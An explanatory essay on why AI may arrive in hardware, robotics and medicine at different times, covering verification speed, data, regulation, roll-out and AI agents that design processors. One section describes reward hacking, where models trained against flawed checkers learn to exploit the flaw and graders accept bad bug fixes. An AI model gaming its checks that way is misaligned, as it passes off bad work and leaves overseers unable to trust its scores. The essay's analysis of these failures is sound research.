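# Why AI may reach hardware, robotics and medicine in different years

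## What does it mean for AI to arrive in a sector, and why would the dates differ?

Sector arrival is the date on which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of use in one part of the economy. This date can differ between sectors, and researchers disagree about which sectors AI will reach first and why. Hardware, robotics and medicine are useful to compare because people in these fields check their work, gather data and answer to regulators in very different ways.

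Hardware means the design of chips and other engineered devices, such as the layout of a processor or the shape of an antenna. Robotics means machines that act in the physical world, such as factory arms, humanoids and driverless cars. Medicine includes drugs, diagnosis and treatment. Some technologies fit more than one sector, such as a surgical robot, which is a moving machine used to treat patients. A forecaster who counts one should say which sector it is counted in.

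A forecaster also has to say how much use counts as arrival. In May and June 2026 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around it. Most of these organisations would therefore meet a standard of regular use but not one of redesigned workflows. Sectors also usually change gradually. The research group Forethought, in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), expects such changes to build up fairly continuously, and uses thresholds mainly so that their order can be discussed.

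### Readiness, permission and roll-out

Readiness is the point at which an AI system can do the work well enough under real conditions, including the bad lighting and unusual cases that a demonstration leaves out. Permission is the point at which the law, a regulator or a professional body allows people to use the system. Roll-out is the time from first permitted use to use at scale, including manufacturing and the slow process of changing how organisations work.

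A sector can be early on one of these and late on another, as happened with eye screening in the United States. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so doctors recommend regular eye exams. A program called IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. Its result advises the doctor either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in twelve months (ACP, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018).

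Evidence that the program was ready came early, from a trial that tested it on 900 primary-care patients and compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The program correctly identified 87.2 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90.7 per cent of those who did not, against targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. The trial ended in 2017, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and in April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, announced that it had authorised the program.

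*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports on an analysis of the records of almost five million American patients with diabetes. Clinics had been able to bill for AI screening under its own code since January 2021, yet by the end of 2023 only about 0.09 per cent of the patients had received it. Use barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while the older kind of remote imaging, read by a person, grew by 185 per cent. The records come from 62 healthcare organisations and are not nationally representative, but no plausible correction for this would turn 0.09 per cent into wide use.

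Part of the delay is financial. The national payment for an AI reading was about $40 in 2023, and clinics had to buy the camera and connect the software to their records. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (December 2025) still described uptake as minimal.

One successful trial also didn't settle whether AI screening was ready for use. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a comparison of seven algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, in which the algorithms caught between 51 and 86 per cent of patients with the disease. In Thailand, a different system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images as too poor to read. A system may therefore be ready for one clinic but not another. Roll-out also varies by country. Singapore has deployed AI eye screening nationally, and Scotland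 adopted automated triage of images in 2011, both within organised screening programmes of a kind that the United States lacks.

Permission is the easiest of the three to count, but it is not enough to show that AI has arrived. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, count 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, and warn that "authorization is not adoption". Authorisation also doesn't prove that a device benefits patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link only three of the 1,357 devices it examined to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may work well, but authorisation alone doesn't show that they do.

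### A simple model of arrival

A system cannot spread until it is both good enough and allowed, so the later of those two dates starts the clock:

**arrival = the later of readiness and permission + roll-out**

Suppose a system will be good enough to use in 2028, the regulator permits its use from 2027, and roll-out to the chosen level takes three years. Roll-out can't begin until the system is both ready and permitted, which happens in 2028, so arrival falls in 2031. Permission in 2025 would not bring arrival forward, because the system still wouldn't be ready until 2028. The table works through other changes to the same case.

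| Change to the invented case | Readiness | Permission | Roll-out | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2027 | 3 years | 2031 |
| Permission two years earlier | 2028 | 2025 | 3 years | 2031 |
| Permission two years later | 2028 | 2029 | 3 years | 2032 |
| Readiness one year earlier | 2027 | 2027 | 3 years | 2030 |
| Readiness two years earlier | 2026 | 2027 | 3 years | 2030 |
| Roll-out one year shorter | 2028 | 2027 | 2 years | 2030 |

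If the system is ready one year sooner, it arrives one year sooner. Being ready two years sooner gains nothing more, because the system then has to wait for the regulator. McKinsey describes the same pattern in the history of electricity. Engineers first struggled to generate enough power. Once they had solved that, the limits of the grid became apparent, and the large gains in productivity came only after manufacturers redesigned their factories around the electric motor.

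The eye-screening program was ready in 2017 and received permission in 2018. It arrived in 2018 if arrival means the first lawful sale, but if arrival means reaching one per cent of American patients with diabetes, it had still not arrived by the end of 2023, after more than five years of roll-out.

The model is crude in at least two ways. It gives readiness and permission separate dates, but regulators commonly want evidence of readiness before they grant permission, so a delay in one can delay the other. It also assumes that roll-out starts afterwards, but a manufacturer can build a factory before the licence comes through, and early use can produce data that improves the system. In some work, only readiness and roll-out affect the date, because no permission is needed. For example, an engineer who uses AI to lay out a chip does not ordinarily need a regulator to approve the method.

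### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes similar stages in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. New research ideas, he writes, take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. The second time scale, hype, is much faster. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more for software, even though extra copies cost nothing to make, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy, in his account, has always taken over fifty years of continuous deployment.

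Brooks mostly uses examples he watched himself. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxi. In 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

These stages only partly match the simple model. A laboratory demonstration falls short of readiness, deployment at scale is roll-out, and a reshaped economy is arrival at a very high level of use. Permission has no time scale of its own. Hype is not a necessary stage, but it explains the mistake that worries Brooks most, which is hearing of a research result and expecting the economic change within a few years.

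The intervals may not be as fixed as Brooks believes. A reader of the essay suggested that they are getting shorter, and Brooks answered that people had thought the same in every one of his examples. McKinsey's figures support the reader. Steam power took about a century to go from commercial launch to its peak effect on economic growth, electricity took about 40 years, and computers and the internet took about 25. Forethought adds that smartphones and navigation apps went from niche to very widespread in less than a decade. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since it is much easier for many people to own smartphones than for a technology to reshape the economy. Still, the times vary enough that a forecaster should estimate roll-out separately for each sector.

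Brooks's own record also shows how a level of use can shift. In 2018 he predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he meant cars with no human help. When he reviewed the forecast in 2026, he chose to count services in which a remote operator can intervene. This made his prediction harder to fulfil, and he disclosed the change. A forecaster who changed a definition without saying so could make a failed prediction look correct.

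### Learning from checked results

Much of the argument about readiness depends on how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make whatever scored well more likely next time. Engineers repeat this many times. Scoring requires verification, which means finding out whether a proposed result is right or good enough.

Tasks differ in how long it takes to verify a solution. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei contrasts a sudoku puzzle with a new diet. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid at once. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but researchers would need years to learn whether it benefits people. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

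A feedback cycle is one round of proposing a result, checking it and learning from the check. If a check takes one second, a computer can run 86,400 of them in a day, one after another. If a check requires following patients for a year, researchers can complete at most ten cycles in a decade. Following many patients at once yields more information per cycle, but the next cycle still can't start until the year ends. Researchers can shorten the cycle with a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one. For example, engineers simulate a chip before it is built, and doctors may track a blood marker instead of waiting to see who survives. A proxy is useful only to the extent that its results agree with those of the slower measurement.

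### Three explanations of the order

Three rival views offer different reasons why sectors would arrive in different years.

- **The verification argument.** Sectors with faster and cheaper verification get capable AI earlier. More feedback cycles fit into each year, so systems there improve sooner.
- **The data-supply view.** Sectors with more usable training data get capable AI earlier. Where people have recorded little of the work in a form that a model can learn from, somebody must first collect it.
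- **The regulatory-calendar view.** Dates of legal permission, more than technical progress, set the order of sectors. Two equally capable systems can arrive years apart if only one of them needs a licence.

In the simple model, the verification argument and the data-supply view are about readiness, while the regulatory-calendar view is about permission. None is mainly about roll-out, which delayed eye screening. Brooks emphasizes roll-out, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly.

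### Why the order matters

Forethought argues that the order in which AI transforms sectors matters, even if it eventually transforms all of them, because early changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when later changes come. Its essay compares several imagined futures. In one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and produces extremely advanced systems while the world is still much like today's. In another, AI systems first spread through the economy, so people learn to handle them by trial and error, while new fortunes and mass redundancies alter politics. Preparations that suit the first future may work poorly in the second.

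The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to hardware, robotics and medicine. If better chips came first, they could make it cheaper to train the models that control robots. Capable laboratory robots could then run some of the experiments that drug researchers now wait for. If the order were different, each field would go without that help for longer.

Forethought also suggests that people can influence the order by investing more in some technologies, or by speeding up or slowing down their adoption. It sees more leverage in the early changes than in the late ones, because early changes are easier to predict and only people alive before they happen can prepare for them. One objection is that everyone should concentrate on the most powerful future systems, because these could arrive before anything else has time to matter. Forethought replies that technology seldom advances in large jumps,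 and that present systems already seem close to ones that could bring about important changes. It bases these arguments on general patterns and supports them with hypothetical scenarios, and it is more confident that the question of order matters than in any answer to it.

How much anyone can influence when AI arrives in a sector depends on which date is holding it back. In the invented case above, getting permission two years sooner would not have changed the arrival date, but shortening roll-out by a year would have brought it forward by a year.

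## Why might work that is quickly checked be automated first?

Supporters of the verification argument rarely write out every step, but it needs five:

1. AI models improve at work they can practise.
2. Practice needs a score.
3. Fast, cheap and accurate scoring allows more practice.
4. So models improve first at work that people or programs can check quickly.
5. So the sectors where people do such work get capable AI first.

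Steps 1 to 4 are about tasks, such as fixing a bug or placing components on a chip. Step 5 is about sectors, and it doesn't follow from the other steps alone, because a sector contains many tasks and a few slow ones could delay the rest.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's criteria

Wei published the verifier's law in July 2025 and tied it to five conditions. AI is easiest to train, according to Wei, when:

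- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes only a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of a check closely follows the real quality of the solution; and
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can quickly check whether the eleven fit, and it can rank two answers by size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests large numbers of candidate solutions, works on problems of this kind. Wei argues that a neural network learns most from many small adjustments, each guided by an informative score. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

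Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers set for it, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to check are unlikely to become popular, so there are few of them to compare with the ones AI has solved.

The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gave a shorter list in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He argued that AI can practise a task if the setting is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Resetting, which isn't on Wei's list, matters a great deal for physical work. A program can restart a game of chess instantly, but if a robot drops a glass, somebody has to clean up and replace it. Where AI can't practise, Karpathy expects it to rely on imitating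 people or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

Parts of this argument are older than today's language models. In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published criteria for work that suits machine learning, including clear feedback and plentiful data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later turned the idea into a scoring system with 23 equally weighted factors. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), these included the availability of data, the speed of outputs and the stakes, with low-stakes work rated more suitable. The verification argument and the data-supply view therefore started out on the same list, and became competing explanations only when people asked which of the two constraints holds AI back more.

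### How many checks fit into a year

The table shows how many checks fit into a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, if each must finish before the next begins. A twelve-hour check could be an overnight chip simulation, and a six-year check could be a long clinical trial. The last column is based on a hypothetical design that needs twenty rounds of improvement, each building on the one before.

| Time for one check | Checks in a year | Time for twenty rounds |
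|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 3.15 million | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 12 hours | 730 | 10 days |
| 4 months | 3 | 6 years 8 months |
| 6 years | one-sixth of a check | 120 years |

These figures exaggerate some of the differences because they leave out the rest of the feedback cycle. Suppose that proposing a result and learning from the check take an hour. A ten-second check then allows about 8,700 cycles a year and a twelve-hour check about 670, so the faster field completes about 13 times as many cycles instead of over 4,000 times as many. Cutting the check from ten seconds to one would add almost no cycles. For checks that last months or years, the extra hour makes no practical difference.

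Running checks in parallel helps with some of this. A laboratory that tests 1,000 designs at once, for four months each, gets 3,000 results a year instead of three. It can also test the same design many times and average the results, which reduces random error. If there are few enough possible designs, it may not need a second round. A design with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and a large laboratory could test them all at once.

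But a design with thirty such choices has over a billion versions. The laboratory can't test them all, so it must use each round's results to choose what to test next, and each round still takes four months. It could start a new batch every week, but it would then have to design each one without the results of batches started in the previous four months. Parallel checks also cost more, since a thousand tests use a thousand sets of materials. And if the test measures the wrong thing, repeating it and averaging the results makes the answer more precise but doesn't correct the error.

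### When the fast score is wrong

Software has some of the fastest checks of any field, but they still accept bad work. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed writes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In AI training, this causes reward hacking. *Veritas* (2026) explains that if a checker has a flaw, training makes the model better at exploiting the flaw instead of better at the task.

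*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the checkers used by three benchmarks for AI agents that operate a computer with a more carefully built one. The benchmarks' checkers passed more than 20 per cent of the attempts that the careful checker counted as failures.

A checker that wrongly passes 20 per cent of failed attempts does the most harm early in training. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. If the checker passes all 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, 18 of the 28 attempts it rewards are wrong. Once the model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the same checker rewards 84, of which only 4 are wrong. Fast checking doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because a model that makes three million attempts has more chances to find a flaw in the checker than one that makes three.

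Reed thinks that for most work no check can be both fast and accurate, because the necessary information doesn't exist until somebody uses the product. For example, nobody can simulate what millions of customers will prefer before they choose. If so, AI companies would have to put their systems to work in the economy to improve them, and would learn only as fast as real events unfold. Reed admits that parts of this are a guess. The argument is most persuasive for work like business strategy, where success depends on how other people react, and less persuasive for antenna design, where performance depends on physics.

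### Paying for better checks

Wei points out that preparation can also make a task much easier to verify. Reading code to see whether it works is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can run them on every later attempt. Similarly, once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics competition, checking each answer takes almost no effort.

AI is starting to do some of this preparation. *Veritas* describes a system that writes checkers for AI agents' tasks. On one benchmark, its verdicts had an agreement score of 0.79 with the official ones, where 1 would be perfect. The best of seven alternatives scored 0.73. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an AI agent built a checker about 70 per cent as good as a human expert's in 5 per cent of the time, starting with no instructions from the expert.

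Some work may also look impossible to check only because AI is still bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, and scored every attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have found almost no difference between them. This was a single coding task, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. Still, it is a reason to check whether a field rated as unverifiable is hard to verify in itself or only looks that way because of the limits of current models.

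Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. Even writing could be scored by a panel of AI judges. But some results take time to arrive no matter how much money is spent, and there isn't always a trustworthy proxy to check in the meantime.

### What laboratories choose to train on

AI may improve slowly at a task that is easy to check if nobody trains it to do that task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a recent speed-up in four measures of AI progress. Three of them rose faster after companies introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming,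 where checking is easy, so the result fits step 4. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed one. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and a computer scores the result, so checking is easy here too. Epoch AI suggests that the lack of a speed-up is due to companies not having focused their training on this unusual setting. If so, easy checking makes it possible for models to practise a task, but companies still have to choose to train them on it.

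Karpathy's views moved in the same direction in 2026. In April he posted an AI-written summary of a talk he had given, and the summary contains this rough formula:

**capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value**

In the talk itself, Karpathy put it more simply, as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example was chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He believes this was largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data to GPT-4's training.

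The formula has no units, so it can't be used for calculations, but because it multiplies its factors, raising the others achieves little if one is close to zero. A field with perfect checks and no training data would therefore lag, as the data-supply view predicts. The formula also makes AI's success in programming harder to interpret. Code is easy to check, but it is also valuable, plentiful online and familiar to the people who build AI, and any of these could explain why that success came early. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study work that is easy to check but has little data or commercial value, or the reverse.

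### Do skills spread to work that is hard to check?

Step 4 assumes that practising one kind of work mainly makes a model better at that kind. If training on mathematics and code also makes a model better at law or nursing, checkable work might be automated only slightly earlier than uncheckable work.

Researchers haven't settled this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that companies probably didn't train them on. Models also rebuild large programs almost as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results show skill spreading to other tasks, but those tasks are also easy to check. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that models may have some general ability that helps with everything, or that companies may be working on many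 fields at once.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model in which work produces data as a by-product, and data from one task can improve AI at another. The pattern of these spillovers determines how automation proceeds in the short run. Even if AI eventually takes over every task in the model, it takes over the last ones slowly. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the spillovers are.

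*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. Mertens and colleagues gave 41 models realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of jobs, and asked workers with relevant experience to rate the answers. An answer succeeded if a manager could use it without edits. The success rate was 55.6 per cent in computing and mathematics, 64.9 per cent among healthcare practitioners and 49.8 per cent in law. Computing should have scored well above the other two if success depended only on how easily work can be checked.

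The comparison isn't quite fair, because the computing tasks would have taken a person about 20 hours on average and the healthcare tasks about four. The trend over time is better evidence. Newer models brought broadly similar gains in most job families, whereas step 4 predicts faster gains where checking is easy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR also found broadly similar rates of progress across nine benchmark domains.

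Mertens and colleagues may still have missed the strongest effect of practice. They asked for answers of at most 700 words, put all the necessary information into the prompt and excluded work that requires opening files or using software. Programming agents, by contrast, write code, run it and correct it over many steps, and reinforcement learning has been especially useful for this kind of work. The study's data on newer models also stop in the third quarter of 2025. The results therefore count against a strong version of step 4, in which uncheckable work hardly improves, but are compatible with a weaker one, in which everything improves but checkable work improves faster once AI can act and see the results.

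### Scoring jobs by how well AI could practise them

If the verification argument is right, the features of a job should predict how soon AI will learn it. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built an index to make such predictions. They had an AI model rate 17,951 US job tasks on eight qualities, including how the result would be verified, whether software could simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. Each task's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of its eight ratings, except that tasks needing a human body (43.9 per cent of the total) automatically score zero.

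Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers and stonemasons scored zero. More surprisingly, power plant operators and railway conductors scored high, because instruments show quickly and clearly whether they have done their work correctly. Microbiologists scored low, partly because they work with their hands in a laboratory.

The index measures something older ones don't. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had earlier rated whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, their scores correlate with the index at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38. Most of the agreement came from manual work, which scores low on both indexes. In office work, AI may save time today on tasks that it can't easily practise.

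Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared their index with actual adoption, but their averages can be compared with the success rates Mertens and colleagues measured.

| Job family | Practice score (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink) | Usable without edits (Mertens and colleagues) | Average human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 56.1 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
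| Office and administrative support | 53.2 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Business and finance | 50.4 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 11.7 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 | 68.0% | 4.5 hours |
| Construction | 7.6 | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |

AI did better in the job families with low practice scores, the opposite of what one would expect, probably mainly because the two columns describe different work. Construction has a low practice score because most building work is physical, while Mertens and colleagues tested only the part of the job that involves text, such as writing up an estimate. The table shows that a low score for a whole occupation is a poor guide to the paperwork within it, but it doesn't refute the verification argument. A proper test would compare practice scores and AI performance on the same tasks.

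Another weakness of the index as a test of the argument is that it scores every physical task zero, however easily the task can be checked. It also averages the eight qualities, so a task with no reliable check can still get a high score if it does well on the others. Different assumptions also produce a different ranking. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored tasks partly on the abundance of data and found management among the most exposed occupations, whereas Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink place chief executives low because the success of their decisions is hard to judge or simulate. If AI takes over much of what executives do before it runs power plants, that will be evidence against the verification argument. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index shows where AI can learn, and that when automation happens depends on labour costs and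 investment.

### From tasks to sectors

Even if steps 1 to 4 are correct, a sector won't get AI early if its remaining tasks are slow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on work that AI can do and 40 on work that it can't. The project would take 46 days if AI did its part ten times faster, and would still take 40 if AI did it instantly. Further progress on the easy tasks then saves little time, and the sector has to wait for progress on the hard ones.

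Few tasks are ready for AI to take over completely. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two AI models rate how much of each of 18,796 job tasks a current AI agent could do, and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. Tasks that people could hand over at least in part make up 35.2 per cent of the world's working time, but those they could hand over entirely make up only 2.5 per cent. Human raters who checked a sample of 300 tasks largely agreed with the models.

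Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also recorded obstacles to automation. Sometimes the work is physical, depends on personal trust, or needs systems and places that an agent can't reach. The law sometimes requires a person to take responsibility. For example, AI can speed up a radiologist's report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign. Reconciling a bank statement with a company's accounts has none of these obstacles, so an agent with access to both can do all of it.

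Prescription refills show the same difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising a refill as a task a language model could greatly speed up. Anthropic (2026) agreed, but hadn't seen anyone use its model Claude for it. Anthropic listed legal limits, special software and human checks as reasons some work is slow to change. A person can check a refill request fairly quickly, so the time needed for checking doesn't explain the delay on its own.

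Even perfect checks leave some work for people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that people can know whether an answer is correct without knowing what to ask for. For example, an engineer with an excellent chip simulator must still decide what the chip is for. In the paper's model, automatic checking reduces the human effort each unusual project needs, but that effort still grows in proportion to the project's size.

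Automating a few easily checked tasks may be enough for a sector to use AI regularly. If arrival instead means that AI does most of the sector's work from start to finish, the date depends much more on the slowest and most heavily regulated tasks.

### When checking costs too much

So far, slow verification has meant slow progress. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it could instead lead people to use AI without checking it. Their model separates two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

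**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience**

The feedback delay is the time until the result is known, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result. The formula counts the whole wait as a cost, even though an expert would do other things in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever approved the work remains responsible until the result is known.

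A firm compares the cost to automate with what a human worker would cost, and the cost to verify with what it is willing to spend on checking. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In an invented example, a person would do a task for $100 and AI would do it for $150. Checking would cost $240, but the firm will pay at most $50 for a check. The firm keeps the human worker. If computing power then doubles, the cost of AI falls to $75, but the cost of checking stays at $240. The firm can now save $25 by using AI, but only if it skips the check, so the task has moved into the runaway risk zone.

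Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms into using AI work without checking it adequately. The firm keeps the savings, while some of the harm from mistakes falls on others or appears years later. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that AI now produces more code than people can review, and that companies often release it anyway. Using one AI system to check another is cheaper than human review, but if the two have similar blind spots, the checking system may approve the other's mistakes.

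Catalini and colleagues' model is consistent with Wei's verification argument about the past. According to Catalini and colleagues, people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. The two accounts differ about what happens next, because Catalini and colleagues apply verification to the finished work and Wei applies it to training. Firms could adopt AI early for a slow-to-check task if it became good enough through skills it learned elsewhere, or merely looked good enough.

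There is little direct evidence yet of the economic shift that the model describes. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored 19,265 job tasks by whether people mainly produce a first version of the work or judge whether it is correct. If AI had made first versions easier to produce while judgment stayed scarce, employment in jobs that consist mostly of producing should have started to lag behind employment in jobs that consist mostly of judging after language models spread in late 2022. In white-collar work, it had already been growing more slowly since 2012, and Gan found no break in the trend after 2022. The effect may need more time to appear.

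Sectors also differ in whether firms can skip the check. A company can use AI-written marketing plans without anyone's approval, though it may not learn for years whether they worked, but it must show a regulator the results of clinical trials before it can sell a new drug. Slow verification would therefore delay the drug but not the marketing plans, even if AI were equally good at both.

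## How far does fast checking carry hardware design?

Chip companies don't usually need a regulator's approval to sell a processor, but they have a strong financial reason to check their designs. Sending one finished design to a factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). A company that discovers a mistake afterwards may have to pay that much again. Engineers therefore check as much as they can on computers first, and these checks make chip design one of the best cases for the verification argument.

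### From specification to working chip

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do and how fast, small and power-efficient it must be. Engineers then describe its circuits in code, usually Verilog. They call this register-transfer level (RTL) code because it sets out how data move between small stores called registers. A simulator runs test programs on the design and compares the results with the correct ones. Engineers can also use formal tools to try to prove that a rule, such as "two units never write to the same place at once", holds for every possible input.

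Once the logic works, layout software converts it into physical components, places them on the chip and connects them with wires. Other programs check whether signals will arrive in time and whether the factory can make the layout. The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. When the first chips come back, engineers run them, measure them and look for faults. Fixing a serious fault in the circuits usually requires another round of fabrication.

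The times below are rough, because a small processor is far easier to check than a large one.

| Stage | How engineers check the result | Typical time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Simulation and formal proof | Seconds or minutes for a small block, days for a whole chip; often over half of total spending |
| Physical layout | Timing, power and manufacturing-rule checks | Hours for a small processor, a day or more for a large block |
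| Fabrication | The factory makes the first chips | Three months or more; tens of millions of dollars |
| Finished part | Engineers run and measure real chips | Months |

Krishna and colleagues estimate that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers.

Companies spend so much on simulation because fabrication is expensive. Suppose a fabrication run costs $30 million and an extra week of simulation costs $200,000. The extra week is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of a failed run by more than about 0.7 percentage points, even before counting the months a second run would take.

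### Agents that design whole processors

Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave an AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. They also gave the agent Spike, a program that simulates correct RISC-V behaviour, so that it could check its design's behaviour against it. In 12 hours, without human help, the agent produced several versions of a processor called VerCore, each complete down to the layout.

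It did this by repeatedly testing and fixing its work. In one test, the third value that VerCore stored differed from Spike's. The agent traced the signals and found that this happened because the processor still carried out an instruction that it should have discarded after a jump in the program.

The agent at first reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary software, and assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip. It later corrected this assumption using reports on signal timing. Fast checks let it recover from a mistake that an experienced designer would be unlikely to make, but it wasted time and computing power before it did.

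The checks helped only with what the specification asked for. When it set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a processor that handled some instructions much less efficiently. VerCore also missed one target, running at 1.48 GHz (billion clock cycles a second) instead of 1.6. Its benchmark score about matches that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011.

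No factory has made VerCore. Kundu explains in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that its developers first tested it only in simulation, and that its layout uses an academic model of a factory process. By July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) had reported a working version on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit. An FPGA tests the logic in real hardware, but it can't show how fast the final chip would run or how much power it would use.

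FPGAs can give an agent better feedback than simulation alone. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor, measured its performance on an FPGA board and used the results to decide what to change next. A person set the goals, suggested the big changes and decided when to stop. Engineers also helped with debugging in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), which produced two simple processors, one of them running on an FPGA.

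Start-ups have since tried more ambitious designs. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes Redwood, a chip design from Architect Labs for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification and an AI system wrote and verified the logic, all in less than two weeks. Redwood can run models with over a billion parameters, but so far only on an FPGA. The chip itself has not been manufactured, but it is projected to deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer.

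Frostbite, a new processor architecture designed by AI agents, is at a similar stage. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor in tests before fabrication. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so tuning accounts for part of the higher figure.

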